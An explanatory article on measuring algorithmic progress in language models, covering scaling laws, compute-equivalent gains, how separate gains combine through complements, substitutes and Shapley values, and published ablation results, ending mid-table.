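# Crediting AI progress to specific algorithmic changes, and whether the results can forecast dangerous capabilities

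## What it means to credit progress to an algorithm

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It accounts for part of the improvement in AI systems, and the rest comes from developers using more chips and running them for longer. Forecasters often try to separate the two parts, and some also divide the algorithmic part among particular inventions, such as a new network design or a better way of adjusting the network during training. Most of the evidence concerns language models, which learn by predicting text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

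"Algorithm" has a loose meaning here. *AI software progress*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, covers better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms, because all of them let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation. This looseness is hard to avoid because analysts usually measure performance, subtract what extra computation explains, and credit algorithms with the remainder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the Solow residual, the economic growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of capital and labour. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects that most of the remainder in AI comes from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer.

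### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

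Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the passage. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, which is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

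In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his post at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity covers only the initial text-prediction stage of training and does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

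A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems. Benchmark scores are usually closer than loss to what people want to know about a model, but harder to extrapolate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, meaning a hard metric such as loss, from capabilities, meaning the problems a model can solve in the real world. Capabilities may emerge abruptly even though performance improves continuously.

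Loss falls with compute in a regular way. A formula that describes this fall is a scaling law, and the simplest one is

L = E + A / Cᵃ

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. A sets the size of the removable part. The scaling exponent a sets how steeply that part falls as compute grows. Ho and colleagues start from a longer version with separate terms for model size and quantity of data. The short version holds when developers divide their compute well between the two.

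Exponents are small, so adding compute alone reduces loss slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the removable loss, and halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. These formulas summarise past experiments and may not hold at untested scales.

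### Ablations

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a system to measure how much it contributed. Normalization is a good example because nearly every current language model uses it. These models are transformers, a network design from 2017 that passes numbers through a stack of layers. A normalization step rescales the numbers so that they don't become too large or too small. Modern transformers typically use a simplified form, RMSNorm, and apply it before each layer's main computation, whereas the original design normalized afterwards.

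To ablate this component, researchers train a modern transformer and record how much compute it needs to reach a chosen loss. They then restore the old normalization, leave everything else unchanged, and train again to the same loss. The ratio of the compute used in the two runs is the component's measured contribution. Gundlach and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a small transformer and measured a contribution of less than 2× for normalization. They also note that RMSNorm makes training more stable and reliable. Comparing operation counts captures little of this benefit, although it would matter a lot to a developer whose expensive run fails partway through.

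### Compute-equivalent gain

Innovations improve different things, so their raw scores are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 10% greater accuracy on a mathematics benchmark and 10% lower perplexity, and compares such improvements by converting them into compute. An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 3×10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and the new method needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3×.

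The scaling law shows what lies behind such a number. Rearranged, it gives the compute that a method needs for a target loss:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/a)

If two methods have the same E and a and differ only in A, the gain is (A_old / A_new)^(1/a) at every target loss. With an exponent of 0.093, 1/a is almost 11, so small differences in loss turn into large differences in compute. For example, a method that cuts the removable loss by 5% has a gain of about 1.7×. If the two methods differ in a, the gain changes with the amount of compute, so no single number describes it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute and treat a figure such as 3× as its value at one amount of compute.

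The size of a gain also depends on the task used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for techniques that developers apply after initial training, including InstructGPT, OpenAI's method for fine-tuning a model on human examples and preferences. They put InstructGPT's gain above 3,900× for following instructions but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. A forecaster cannot judge from either figure alone how much the model improved overall.

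Forecasters describe continuing improvement in methods by the gain per year or, equivalently, by the halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed level of performance to fall by half. For an annual gain g, the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. A gain of 2× a year gives a halving time of 12 months, 3× gives about 7.6 months, and 10× gives about 3.6 months.

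Effective compute combines growth in training compute and algorithmic progress in one figure. It is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. For example, a developer who trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020, has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. The figure would be different for another reference year, so it means little if the year isn't given.

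Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15×. Analysts can take logarithms to turn these rates into percentage shares, which in this case credits 59% of the growth to compute and 41% to algorithms. The shares depend heavily on the growth estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training compute grows about 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 2× to 6×. Over that range, compute's share falls from 70% to 47%.

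### Why forecasters want the split

Some forecasts don't require crediting past progress to specific algorithms. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and its top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166. A forecaster who expects chips, data and research effort to keep growing as they have can add 14 points and predict 180 for September 2027.

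Problems arise when one input departs from its trend, and compute may soon do so. The leading companies have increased their compute faster than the world's total supply of AI chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI expects that this could tie their growth more closely to total chip production within a few years. Training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that around 2027 they will reach nine months, the point beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. A treaty or law could also cap compute.

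The effect of a cap on training compute depends on how progress is split between compute and algorithms. Using the figures from Bengio and colleagues, if compute stopped growing and algorithmic efficiency improved 6× a year, the progress that now takes one year would take 1.9 years. If efficiency improved 2× a year, it would take 3.3 years. Both estimates assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Under that assumption, a cap on compute would eventually stop capabilities from improving.

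Automated research would also disturb the trend, by speeding up algorithmic progress while the supply of chips lags behind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. How much this speeds up overall AI progress depends on the share that algorithms contribute. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the current speed-up of engineering work at 1.6×, but that of overall progress at only 1.15× to 1.2×. The overall figure is lower because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to algorithmic progress alongside compute for experiments, and algorithmic progress is perhaps 60% to 80% of the total. A software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware held fixed, would have to come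 from algorithmic progress alone.

A smaller developer trying to catch up cannot match the leaders' spending, so it depends on cheaper chips and better methods. Both have cut costs sharply in the past. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. How much a smaller developer benefits from algorithmic progress depends on which inventions produced the gain, as well as on its total size. A published technique that works at any scale helps everyone, while a trade secret helps only its owner until it leaks. A technique that helps only in enormous training runs does little for a developer who cannot afford one.

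Many arms-control proposals for AI face the same issue because they rely on monitoring large computing clusters. In December 2026, LessWrong user backslashN pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and worried that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the disclosure covered most of the year's models and that the strongest may have used more. If better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model threefold each year, and this holds at smaller scales, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4×10²⁴ in three years.

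### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability, such as skilled hacking or help with biological weapons, that could cause large-scale harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, deception and the ability to build new AI systems. The harms it considers include tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can acquire such an ability without its developer intending it to.

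Forecasters care about when a capability will first appear because developers and governments need to have tests for it, protection against model theft and release rules ready before then. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders on compute to reach it first, so a government may initially have only a few companies to watch.

As training becomes cheaper, more actors can build a model with the same ability, including some who are careless or malicious. Society has until then to build defences, for example by using the leading models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in every field. Biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior model offers little protection, so the falling cost of reproducing a model's abilities matters most there.

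### A gap in the accounts

Estimates of past algorithmic progress differ by a factor of more than 200. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to language models published between 2012 and 2023, and its trend implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000× by the end of that period. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible, but their small-scale experiments and estimates from other papers together accounted for less than 100×. Spread evenly over ten years, 22,000× is 2.7× a year, and 100× is 1.6× a year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match today's best model through better methods alone in under five years at the faster rate, or in ten at the slower rate.

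## When separate gains multiply and when they do not

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied separate estimates to get the total gain of under 100× that they could trace to particular inventions. Researchers conventionally assume that gains multiply, so if one change doubles efficiency and another triples it, a developer who adopts both needs a sixth of the compute. This is true only if each change gives the same gain regardless of which other changes the developer adopts and how much compute they use. Small invented examples show how large the error can be when either condition fails.

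### Complements and substitutes

Suppose an old system needs 100 units of compute to reach a target loss. Change A alone lowers the requirement to 90 units, and so does change B. Together they lower it to 50. The joint gain is 2× because each change makes the other more useful, a relationship economists call complementarity.

A researcher could estimate the joint gain by adding each change separately to the old system. Each one reduces the requirement from 100 units to 90, a gain of 1.11×, and the product of the two gains is 1.23×. The researcher could instead remove one change at a time from the new system, as in a typical ablation. Without A, the new system needs 90 units instead of 50, so A seems to give a gain of 1.8×. The same is true of B, and the product is 3.24×. All of these measurements are accurate, but the actual joint gain is 2×, from 100 units to 50, so the first product is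 much too low and the second much too high.

The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the two changes, which is 2 / 1.23, or 1.62×. It appears only when both changes are present, so adding each one alone to the old system misses it. Reverting A removes both A's own 1.11× gain and the 1.62× interaction. Reverting B also removes the interaction, so multiplying the two losses counts it twice.

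Other changes are substitutes, meaning that they do overlapping work. Two techniques that both keep training stable might behave this way. Suppose that each alone lowers the requirement from 100 to 50, and that both together lower it only to 40. The errors then reverse:

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 100 |
| A alone | 90 | 50 |
| B alone | 90 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 40 |
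| True joint gain | 2× | 2.5× |
| Product from adding each to the old system | 1.23× | 4× |
| Product from reverting each in the new system | 3.24× | 1.56× |

With two changes, the true gain is always the geometric mean of the two products, so a researcher who runs both kinds of experiment can calculate it. This doesn't work with three or more changes, because neither kind of experiment tests a change alongside only some of the others.

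Real innovations can depend on each other in this way. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Adam, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Adam makes transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the leading design for language before the transformer) used other methods. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) raises a more extreme case. Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks, and the tasks that developers collect for it would be useless without the training method. Reverting either would lose the whole gain, so an ablation would attribute all of it to each.

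When Gundlach and colleagues reverted components of a small transformer, the losses from reverting them separately multiplied to more than the loss from reverting them together, so they describe the gains as sub-multiplicative. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run much worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. This analogy describes complements. The label "sub-multiplicative" can mislead because, in the two-change example, complements look sub-multiplicative when a researcher removes them but super-multiplicative when a researcher adds them.

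When changes are substitutes, ablations have the opposite problem and give them too little credit. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) points out that scoring an algorithm by how much worse a collection performs without it penalises groups of similar algorithms, even when having at least one of them is essential. Suppose A and B each halve the compute requirement, but using both reduces it no further. Removing either one alone would leave the requirement unchanged, so an ablation would give neither any credit, although removing both would double the requirement.

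### Dividing the credit

If a researcher adds the changes one after another and measures each step from where the last one ended, the gains from the steps always multiply to exactly the joint gain. In the complements example, A gives 1.11×, B then gives 1.8×, and the product is 2×. However, the credit each change gets depends on the order. Measured in logarithms, whichever complement is added second gets 85% of the gain, while whichever substitute is added first gets 76%.

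The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. For a set of changes S, let C(S) be the compute that a system with those changes needs, and let the value of the set be the logarithm of its gain over the old system:

v(S) = ln( C(no changes) / C(S) )

The share of change i is the average, over all orders of adding the changes, of

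v(S with i) − v(S)

where S is whatever set came before i in that order. In both examples A and B are interchangeable, so they split the gain equally. Each complement gets √2, or 1.41×, and each substitute gets √2.5, or 1.58×.

The rule matters more when the changes have different effects. Suppose A alone lowers the requirement from 100 to 80, B alone does nothing, and both together lower it to 40. Adding A first gives A a gain of 1.25× and B a gain of 2×. Adding B first gives B a gain of 1× and A a gain of 2.5×. Averaging the logarithms across the two orders gives A 1.77× and B 1.41×, which multiply to the correct total of 2.5×. A's share of the total logarithmic gain is then 62%, compared with 24% if A comes first and 100% if B does.

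The Shapley value is the only rule with four attractive properties. The shares add up to the whole. A change that never helps gets nothing, and two changes that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares. If the payoff is the sum of two separate payoffs, each share is the sum of the shares in those two. Calculating the shares can take many experiments, because n changes give 2ⁿ possible systems. Ten changes require 1,024 measurements of compute. Ho and colleagues avoided this by computing Shapley values from a fitted formula, and used those values to divide past improvement between compute and algorithms.

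Using logarithms matters because other units can make independent changes appear to interact. If two unrelated changes each halve the requirement, it falls from 100 to 50 and then to 25. The first change saves 50 units and the second only 25, so they look like substitutes, but in logarithms each is worth ln 2. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) argues more generally that payoffs often fail to add up because the scale used to measure them is distorted, and it estimates a transformation that undoes the distortion. No such transformation can make the gains add up when changes have an effect only in combination, like the reinforcement learning method and its practice tasks.

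Shapley shares divide the credit fairly by these standards, but they don't predict how an untested combination will perform. The two complements get 1.41× each, and so would two independent changes that each gave 1.41× in any setting. A developer who removed A from the final system would need 90 units in the first case and 71 in the second, but could not tell from the shares which to expect. *Shapley Residuals* treats Shapley values as additive approximations to something that may not be additive, and computes a residual for the part they miss. Interactions can also be described separately, but *Beyond Additivity* notes that interaction measures, unlike the Shapley value, have several competing definitions that give different answers.

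The shares also depend on how the researcher lists the changes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that counting a duplicate input to a predictive model as a separate input changes every input's share, even though the model's predictions stay the same. The paper's formulas also apply to the substitutes example. If B comes in two interchangeable versions and the researcher lists them separately, A's share falls from 50% to 41%, and the two versions of B together get 59%. Researchers face many such choices when listing AI innovations, since one may count a "modern optimizer" as a single change while another counts three separate refinements.

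Finally, averaging over every order includes orders that could not have happened. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) propose a "temporal" Shapley value that averages only over orders consistent with the dates of invention. They illustrate it with four algorithms and three problems. Algorithm 1 solves the first two problems, algorithm 2 only the first, algorithm 3 only the second, and algorithm 4 only the third. Algorithms 2 and 3 appeared in 2015, algorithm 1 in 2016 and algorithm 4 in 2017. Each scoring rule gives a different result:

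| Algorithm | Problems solved alone | Problems lost without it | Shapley value | Temporal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The differences are large in practice too. Kotthoff and colleagues compared versions of quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. A version from 2009 sorted fastest and had the highest ordinary Shapley value, but a version from 1961 had the highest temporal Shapley value because it improved most on what existed before. A historian of progress would want the temporal value, while a developer deciding what to remove from a current system needs an ablation, which measures what the system loses without each part.

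### Gains that change with compute

An algorithmic change can interact with compute as well as with other changes, so its gain may depend on the size of the training run. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho explains this with a graph of capability against compute. An innovation that only moves the line sideways gives the same gain at every scale. If it also makes the line steeper, the gain grows as developers scale up. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call these two kinds of innovation compute-independent and compute-dependent.

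Scaling laws make this exact. Suppose that both methods have the same irreducible loss, and that with compute C their removable losses are

old method: A₀ · C^(−a₀)

new method: A₁ · C^(−a₁)

To find the gain at a fixed old budget C, let the new method match the old one with a smaller budget N. Setting the two losses equal gives A₁ · N^(−a₁) = A₀ · C^(−a₀), and therefore N = (A₁/A₀)^(1/a₁) · C^(a₀/a₁). The gain is C divided by N:

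gain at old budget C = (A₀/A₁)^(1/a₁) · C^(1 − a₀/a₁)

Alternatively, one can fix the new method's budget at C and ask how much compute the old method would need to match it. The same steps give

gain at new budget C = (A₀/A₁)^(1/a₀) · C^(a₁/a₀ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero in both formulas, so both reduce to the constant (A₀/A₁)^(1/a). If the new method has the larger exponent, both formulas grow with compute and never level off.

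For example, the old method might have an exponent of 0.08 and the new one 0.10, with A₀ and A₁ set so that the methods perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The gain then grows by a factor of 1.58 for each tenfold increase in the old method's budget, or 1.78 for each tenfold increase in the new method's budget.

| Budget C (FLOP) | Gain if C is the old method's budget | Gain if C is the new method's budget |
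|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.4× | 0.32× |
| 10¹⁶ | 1× | 1× |
| 10²⁰ | 6.3× | 10× |
| 10²⁴ | 40× | 100× |

The two columns describe the same pair of methods. At 10²⁴ FLOP the gain is 40× or 100×, depending only on which method's budget the researcher holds fixed, so a published figure means little without that detail. In a test at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the new method would look worse than the old one. Gains can also shrink as compute grows. Ho and colleagues expect some tokenizers (the rules for cutting text into tokens) and training settings to become less useful in larger runs.

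Gundlach and colleagues define their gain function in terms of the old method's budget. They call its value at one budget a gain multiplier, which describes a particular model rather than a pair of algorithms. In the example, the gain function is (C / 10¹⁶)^0.2, so the multiplier at 10²⁴ FLOP is 40×. The multiplier can rise every year as budgets grow, even though the function and the two algorithms it compares stay the same. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a single test would measure a gain known in advance to be constant, but a gain that varies needs tests at many scales.

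The gain function also has no finite value when the old method's loss levels off above the target, because no amount of compute would bring the loss down to the target.

When gains depend on scale, multiplying them can give the wrong total even if each innovation builds directly on the last. Suppose a third method improves on the second with the same gain function as the second on the first. At 10²⁴ FLOP each step has a multiplier of 40×, so the product is 1,600×. But the second method needs only 2.5×10²² FLOP to match the first, so the third method's advantage has to be measured at that smaller budget, where it is 19×. The true joint gain is about 760×. If gains are instead measured at the new method's budget, the product is too low. Multiplying two gains of 100× gives 10,000×, but the true joint gain is about 32,000×.

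### The choice of reference

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of models that share one design but are trained on exponentially growing amounts of compute. Each is a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, which passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2×, so progress measured against them is 0% a year.

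The formulas explain most of this. When compute grows by a factor of k each year, the gain at the new method's budget grows by a factor of k^(a₁/a₀ − 1). Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of a₀ = 0.067 for LSTMs and a₁ = 0.093 for modern transformers. With those exponents and compute growing 4.1× a year, the gain grows 73% a year. The formula for a fixed old budget gives 48%, so their 63% lies between the two figures. The constant 2× from mixture-of-experts multiplies every year's figure equally, so it does not affect the growth rate.

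The 0% figure depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being constant, which it may not be. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰. Within each study the gain rises with compute, so progress measured against dense transformers would be above zero. The argument still holds, because a series of models with an unchanging design always shows zero progress when measured against that same design.

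Byrnes imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as models got bigger, an analyst who measured against LSTMs would report an extra 10× of algorithmic progress, or about 39% a year, over a period in which no algorithm improved. A commenter objects that real datasets contain models of many sizes from each year, so a good statistical analysis should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. This is right in principle, but the analysis needs a statistical model that lets different designs have different exponents, and enough small recent models and large old ones to estimate them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and more compute tended to arrive together in their data,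 which makes their effects hard to separate.

Using a single fixed reference helps, as it does when economists express prices in the dollars of one year, and Gundlach and colleagues recommend stating one. Two analysts who use the same old method, the same loss and the same budget convention will get consistent figures. Effective compute can then be clearly defined as the compute that the old method would need to reach a given model's loss.

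Under that definition, effective compute measured against a fixed reference is the model's loss restated in different units, so it contains no information about what caused the loss. Suppose the invented exponents are 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, and a developer who already uses the new method increases compute tenfold each year. Effective compute, measured against the old method, grows 17.8× a year. The analyst divides out the tenfold growth in compute and credits algorithms with the remaining 1.78×. That extra growth stops as soon as the developer stops adding compute, because it came from the added compute and not from new research. A forecaster who treated it as an independent trend would wrongly expect it to continue.

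Choosing a reference method amounts to choosing whether the increase in compute or the change of method comes first. Suppose a field moves from the old method at 10²⁰ FLOP to the new method at 10²⁴. The final model has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute measured against the old method, so the total improvement is a factor of 10⁶. Physical compute accounts for 10⁴ of this, which leaves 100× for the algorithm, or 33% of the total on a log scale. If the new method is the reference instead, the first model has only 1.6×10¹⁹ FLOP of effective compute. The total improvement is then about 63,000×, of which 10⁴ is compute and 6.3× is the algorithm, or 17%. The old reference gives the same split as scaling up first and changing the method afterwards, when the change has a larger effect, while the new reference gives the same split as changing the method first. The Shapley value averages the two shares,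 giving 25%.

An analyst could instead compare each year's methods with the previous year's at the current budget, and multiply the annual results. This correctly records no algorithmic progress in years when developers only scale up. But the analyst is still choosing how to assign credit, because this approach attributes all later growth in an old invention's value to compute. If the field above adopted the new method at 10²⁰ FLOP, the analyst would credit the algorithm with a one-time gain of 10× at the new method's budget, and scaling with everything after that.

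### When the logarithms add

A sum of logarithms can serve two purposes. As bookkeeping for one known change, from a particular old system to a particular new one, it is always available: any fixed order gives terms that add up exactly, and so does the Shapley value. Forecasters usually want more than this. They want to say that change i has a gain gᵢ, and that any selection of the changes, at any budget in some range, will have a joint gain G with

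ln G = ln g₁ + ln g₂ + … + ln gₙ

Separate gains multiply only if the changes do not interact. Each change must produce the same gain whether it is the first added to the old system or the last added to complete the new one. A useful test is to revert all the changes together and compare the effect with the product of the effects of reverting each one separately. A mismatch proves that the changes interact, but a match is weaker evidence that they don't, because some changes may strengthen each other's gains while others weaken them, and these interactions can cancel out.

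Each gain must also be constant over the range of compute in question. For methods that follow the simple scaling law, the gain is constant only if the methods being compared have the same exponent and the same irreducible loss.

Gains can be multiplied only if they all refer to the same measure of performance and no improvement is counted twice. Byrnes suspects that double counting inflates some industry estimates, and gives the hypothetical example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. When it buys more chips, communication between them cuts the figure to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. An analyst could reasonably credit the engineers with a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but would count that gain twice by also treating the full capacity of the new chips as growth in compute.

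Small differences between the exponents matter little over a limited range of compute. If the exponents are 0.098 and 0.100, a thousandfold increase in the old method's compute changes the gain by only 15%, well within the error of most estimates. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the same increase multiplies the gain by four.

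## Ablation experiments on language model components

Ablations are the most direct way to measure what an invention contributes, but developers publish few of them. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, which together presented 73 features of design or training as new. For 19 of these, the developers trained otherwise matching models with and without the feature. Another 20 had a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 had no comparison. Most of the evidence on individual contributions comes from researchers who later rebuilt the inventions and tested them, usually on small models.

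### Single components

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations specifically to explain past progress. They first published the results in November 2025 and have since revised many of the figures. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and reverted one component at a time, training each version on C4, a large collection of web text. A new component can change the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, so they tried at least three rates for every version. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

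| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU, which adds a learned gate controlling how much of each number passes through | 1.17× |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal, which adds a fixed wave pattern to each token's numbers | Rotary, which rotates the numbers so that comparisons between tokens reflect their distance apart | 1.44× |
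| Placement of normalization | After each layer's main computation | Before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | Layer normalization, which centres the numbers on zero and rescales them | RMSNorm, which only rescales them | 1.09× |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which uses one step size for all parameters | AdamW, a variant of Adam that adapts the step size to each parameter | 1.67× |
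| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root decay | Cosine decay | Under 1.05× |

Gundlach and colleagues found that no single change doubled efficiency. They also found that papers introducing an invention tend to report significantly larger gains than later papers that test it alongside other inventions.

These experiments were tiny. The models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which at this size takes about 1.6×10¹⁵ FLOP, some 60 billion times less than the largest runs. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. The models also processed only 128 tokens at a time, which may understate the value of rotary encoding, because its inventors designed it to handle longer passages. Gundlach and colleagues cite other estimates of its gain, ranging from 1.1× to 1.7×.

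### Testing the components together

Gundlach and colleagues tested how the gains combine by building a "retro" transformer with the old activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern design would be 3.55× as efficient as the retro one, but the researchers measured only 1.33×.

If 1.33× is right, reverting everything reduces efficiency less than reverting only the placement of normalization, which reduces it by a factor of 1.87. A modern transformer with the old placement would then become about 1.4× more efficient if it were given the other old parts too. The researchers' analogy of a Model T engine in a modern car could explain this. If the engine runs badly with a modern gearbox, fitting the old gearbox too might improve the car.

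The direction of the error suggests that the parts are complements, because removing complements one at a time exaggerates their joint gain.

The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on how the researchers measure the joint gain. The 1.33× comes from scaling laws that they fitted to whole families of modern and retro models, but they did not fit scaling laws for the four separate reversions. In a footnote, they report that individual training curves give a joint gain of 2.7×. The product of the separate gains is then too high by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2.7 before, and reverting everything is worse than reverting any one part. The 2.7× figure is probably the fairer comparison, since it treats the joint change more like the separate ones. If so, the parts do depend on each other, but only modestly.

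A second joint test starts from the LSTM. Multiplying the gains predicts 21.7×, but the measured gain is 7.9×, or 5.9× from individual training curves. The prediction is about 2.7 times too high, as in the first test, but this adds little independent confirmation. The researchers treated the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer as a single change, so the only separate gains in the product are those from the first test. The prediction therefore repeats that test's error.

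Other studies find interactions, especially between the optimizer and the rest of the model. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two refinements to Muon, a newer optimizer. On a standard transformer with a billion parameters, each refinement alone gave a perplexity of 13.64 and the two together gave 13.58, so the gains partly added up. On Gated DeltaNet, a design that replaces the transformer's attention mechanism, each refinement still helped on its own, but the gains no longer added up. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) found that changing the attention mechanism in a small GPT-2 model changed which optimizer performed best. However, it measured how the model's internal representations scale, not how much compute the model needs.

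A developer who only wants a better model can measure the final combination of changes and skip their separate gains. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open language model, tested changes one by one at 1.5 billion parameters and then combined the successful ones at 3 billion. The changes included a new activation function, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The combined model matched the baseline's loss with 30% to 40% fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.4× to 1.7×. This result measures the combined gain at that size, but not how much each change contributed to it.

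### A total of less than 100×

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their joint gain of 7.9× by estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. The product is 75.8×. Ho and colleagues' estimate from published models, 22,000×, is 290 times larger.

The borrowed figures are rough. The 3× for data comes from a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, but the same study claimed a 10× gain for its own new dataset. For mixture-of-experts, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models grows with compute, exceeding 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. Using 10× for data and 7× for mixture-of-experts would raise the total to about 885×, still 25 times too small. The higher figures also come from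 much larger training runs, so they don't belong in a total for models trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Interactions among the tested components cannot explain the shortfall either. If Gundlach and colleagues had ignored them and used the inflated product of 21.7×, the total would have been only 208×. The shortfall must be due to gains that grow with compute, to inventions or interactions outside the experiments, or to an overestimate by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues favour the first explanation because they found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as compute increases.

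### Adding parts to an older model

The experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* added parts to a plain model instead of removing them from a modern one. The researchers used nanoGPT, a small open version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million or 110 million parameters. They trained the plain model for 50,000 steps and recorded its loss. They then calculated an improved model's gain by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps it needed to reach the same loss.

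| Addition | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Product of the three gains | 3.65× | 1.92× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

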